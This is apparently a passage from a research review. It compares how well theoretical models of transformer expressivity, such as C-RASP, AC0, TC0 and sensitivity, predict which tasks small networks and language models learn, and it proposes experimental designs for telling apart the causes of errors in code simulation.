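The table shows how many predictions matched. The last row gives the score of a rule that calls every task hard.

| Theory | What it models | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
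|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | counting | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | hard attention, looking only backwards | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | constant-depth circuits without majority gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | information passed from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | constant-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
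| MPC | computers exchanging messages in rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | how often changing one bit changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Always hard" | nothing | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

For the language models, the rule that ignores the task scores higher than every theory, because the models passed only two of the 17 tasks. A theory may therefore score high in that column mainly because it usually predicts failure.

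At the largest size, the small networks learned only eight of the 17 tasks classed as easy based on TC0. This does not contradict the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on what the networks can compute. The two tasks classed as hard, finding paths in directed and undirected graphs, were also hard in practice. But a theorem about graphs of unlimited size cannot explain why the networks already failed on graphs with eight points.

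Parity is another case where a correct prediction can have the wrong explanation. It is predicted to be hard because it lies outside the star-free languages, AC0 and C-RASP. But the networks failed even on eight-bit strings, of which there are only 256, and got 50% to 59% of their own training examples right. This suggests a problem with training, which fits Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory better than a limit on what the networks can express.

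C-RASP did best in the first two experiments, but it wrongly classed one-hop lookups as hard. Its programs only count, so they cannot search for a position by its content as an attention head does. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for keys of m bits, a C-RASP program for a certain lookup task must have size at least about 2ᵐ/m, while a single softmax head needs width only proportional to m.

The four-layer networks failed at two-hop lookups on all but the shortest inputs. Sanford and colleagues had trained four-layer networks to follow up to four hops, on data that mixed short and long chains. Four layers can therefore be enough, and the difference in results probably comes from the training or the details of the task.

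No position encoding worked for every task. Networks handled longer inputs with one type of encoding for reading a list entry and another for one-hop lookups. For brackets of unlimited depth, they did so without any position encoding, but in only one of five runs.

When the researchers allowed GPT-5 to reason, it passed most of the tasks up to size 128. The seven theories do not cover this case, because they describe a single pass.

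### Tests that can separate the explanations

A theory is more useful for designing a test than for explaining a score. The following table compares three explanations for errors in code simulation. More than one can be true of the same model.

| Test | One pass has too few layers | The model relies on familiar patterns | The model follows the steps but makes small errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the dependency chain | direct answers fail beyond some length, which is greater for deeper models | failure beyond the lengths common in training | steady decline |
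| Add variables | little change, though long copy-only programs may become harder at six | failure when the number is unusual | gradual decline, as lookups get harder |
| Add irrelevant lines | little change | failure if the program looks unfamiliar | slight decline, as the text gets longer |
| Ask for a trace | large improvement | improvement only for familiar kinds of program | improvement, but errors still add up |
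| Supply the correct state before every step | almost every step is right | the same instructions fail repeatedly | rare errors in varying places |
| Alter a familiar routine | no change | answers that fit the original routine | no change |
| Compile a network of the same size | no such network can answer in one pass | the compiled network succeeds | the compiled network succeeds |

The first three tests require programs that vary one property at a time. La Malfa and colleagues did this for critical path length and later for program length. A fuller design would combine, say, three critical path lengths, three program lengths and three numbers of variables, for 27 settings. With 200 programs per setting, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 30 programs, the margin is 18 points, which is too wide to detect a gradual decline.

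The experimenter has to switch off any hidden reasoning to compare direct answers with traces. A third condition can replace the trace with filler of the same length, like the dots that Jason Wei and colleagues used.

Measuring errors step by step can show whether mistakes cause further mistakes. If a model gets 99.5% of steps right when it always starts from the correct state, 78% of 50-step runs should contain no mistakes if errors are independent. A much lower percentage when the model runs continuously would suggest that something makes later steps harder, such as earlier errors or a longer text. Repeating the same program also helps distinguish random errors, which should occur in different places each time, from a misunderstood instruction, which should fail in the same place.

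A compiled network is a fair comparison only if it has the same depth, width, precision and input format as the trained one. If it works, the trained network's failure is not due to a limit on what such networks can express. Failing to build one does not prove such a limit, because suitable weights may still exist. The experimenter can also make small random changes to the compiled weights. For parity and similar functions, Hahn and Rofin's theorem predicts that even tiny changes will ruin the answers on long enough inputs.

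Wrong answers on altered routines are more informative than the score. For the Padovan program with n = 10, an answer of 11 or 13 suggests a small slip, while 55 suggests confusion with Fibonacci.
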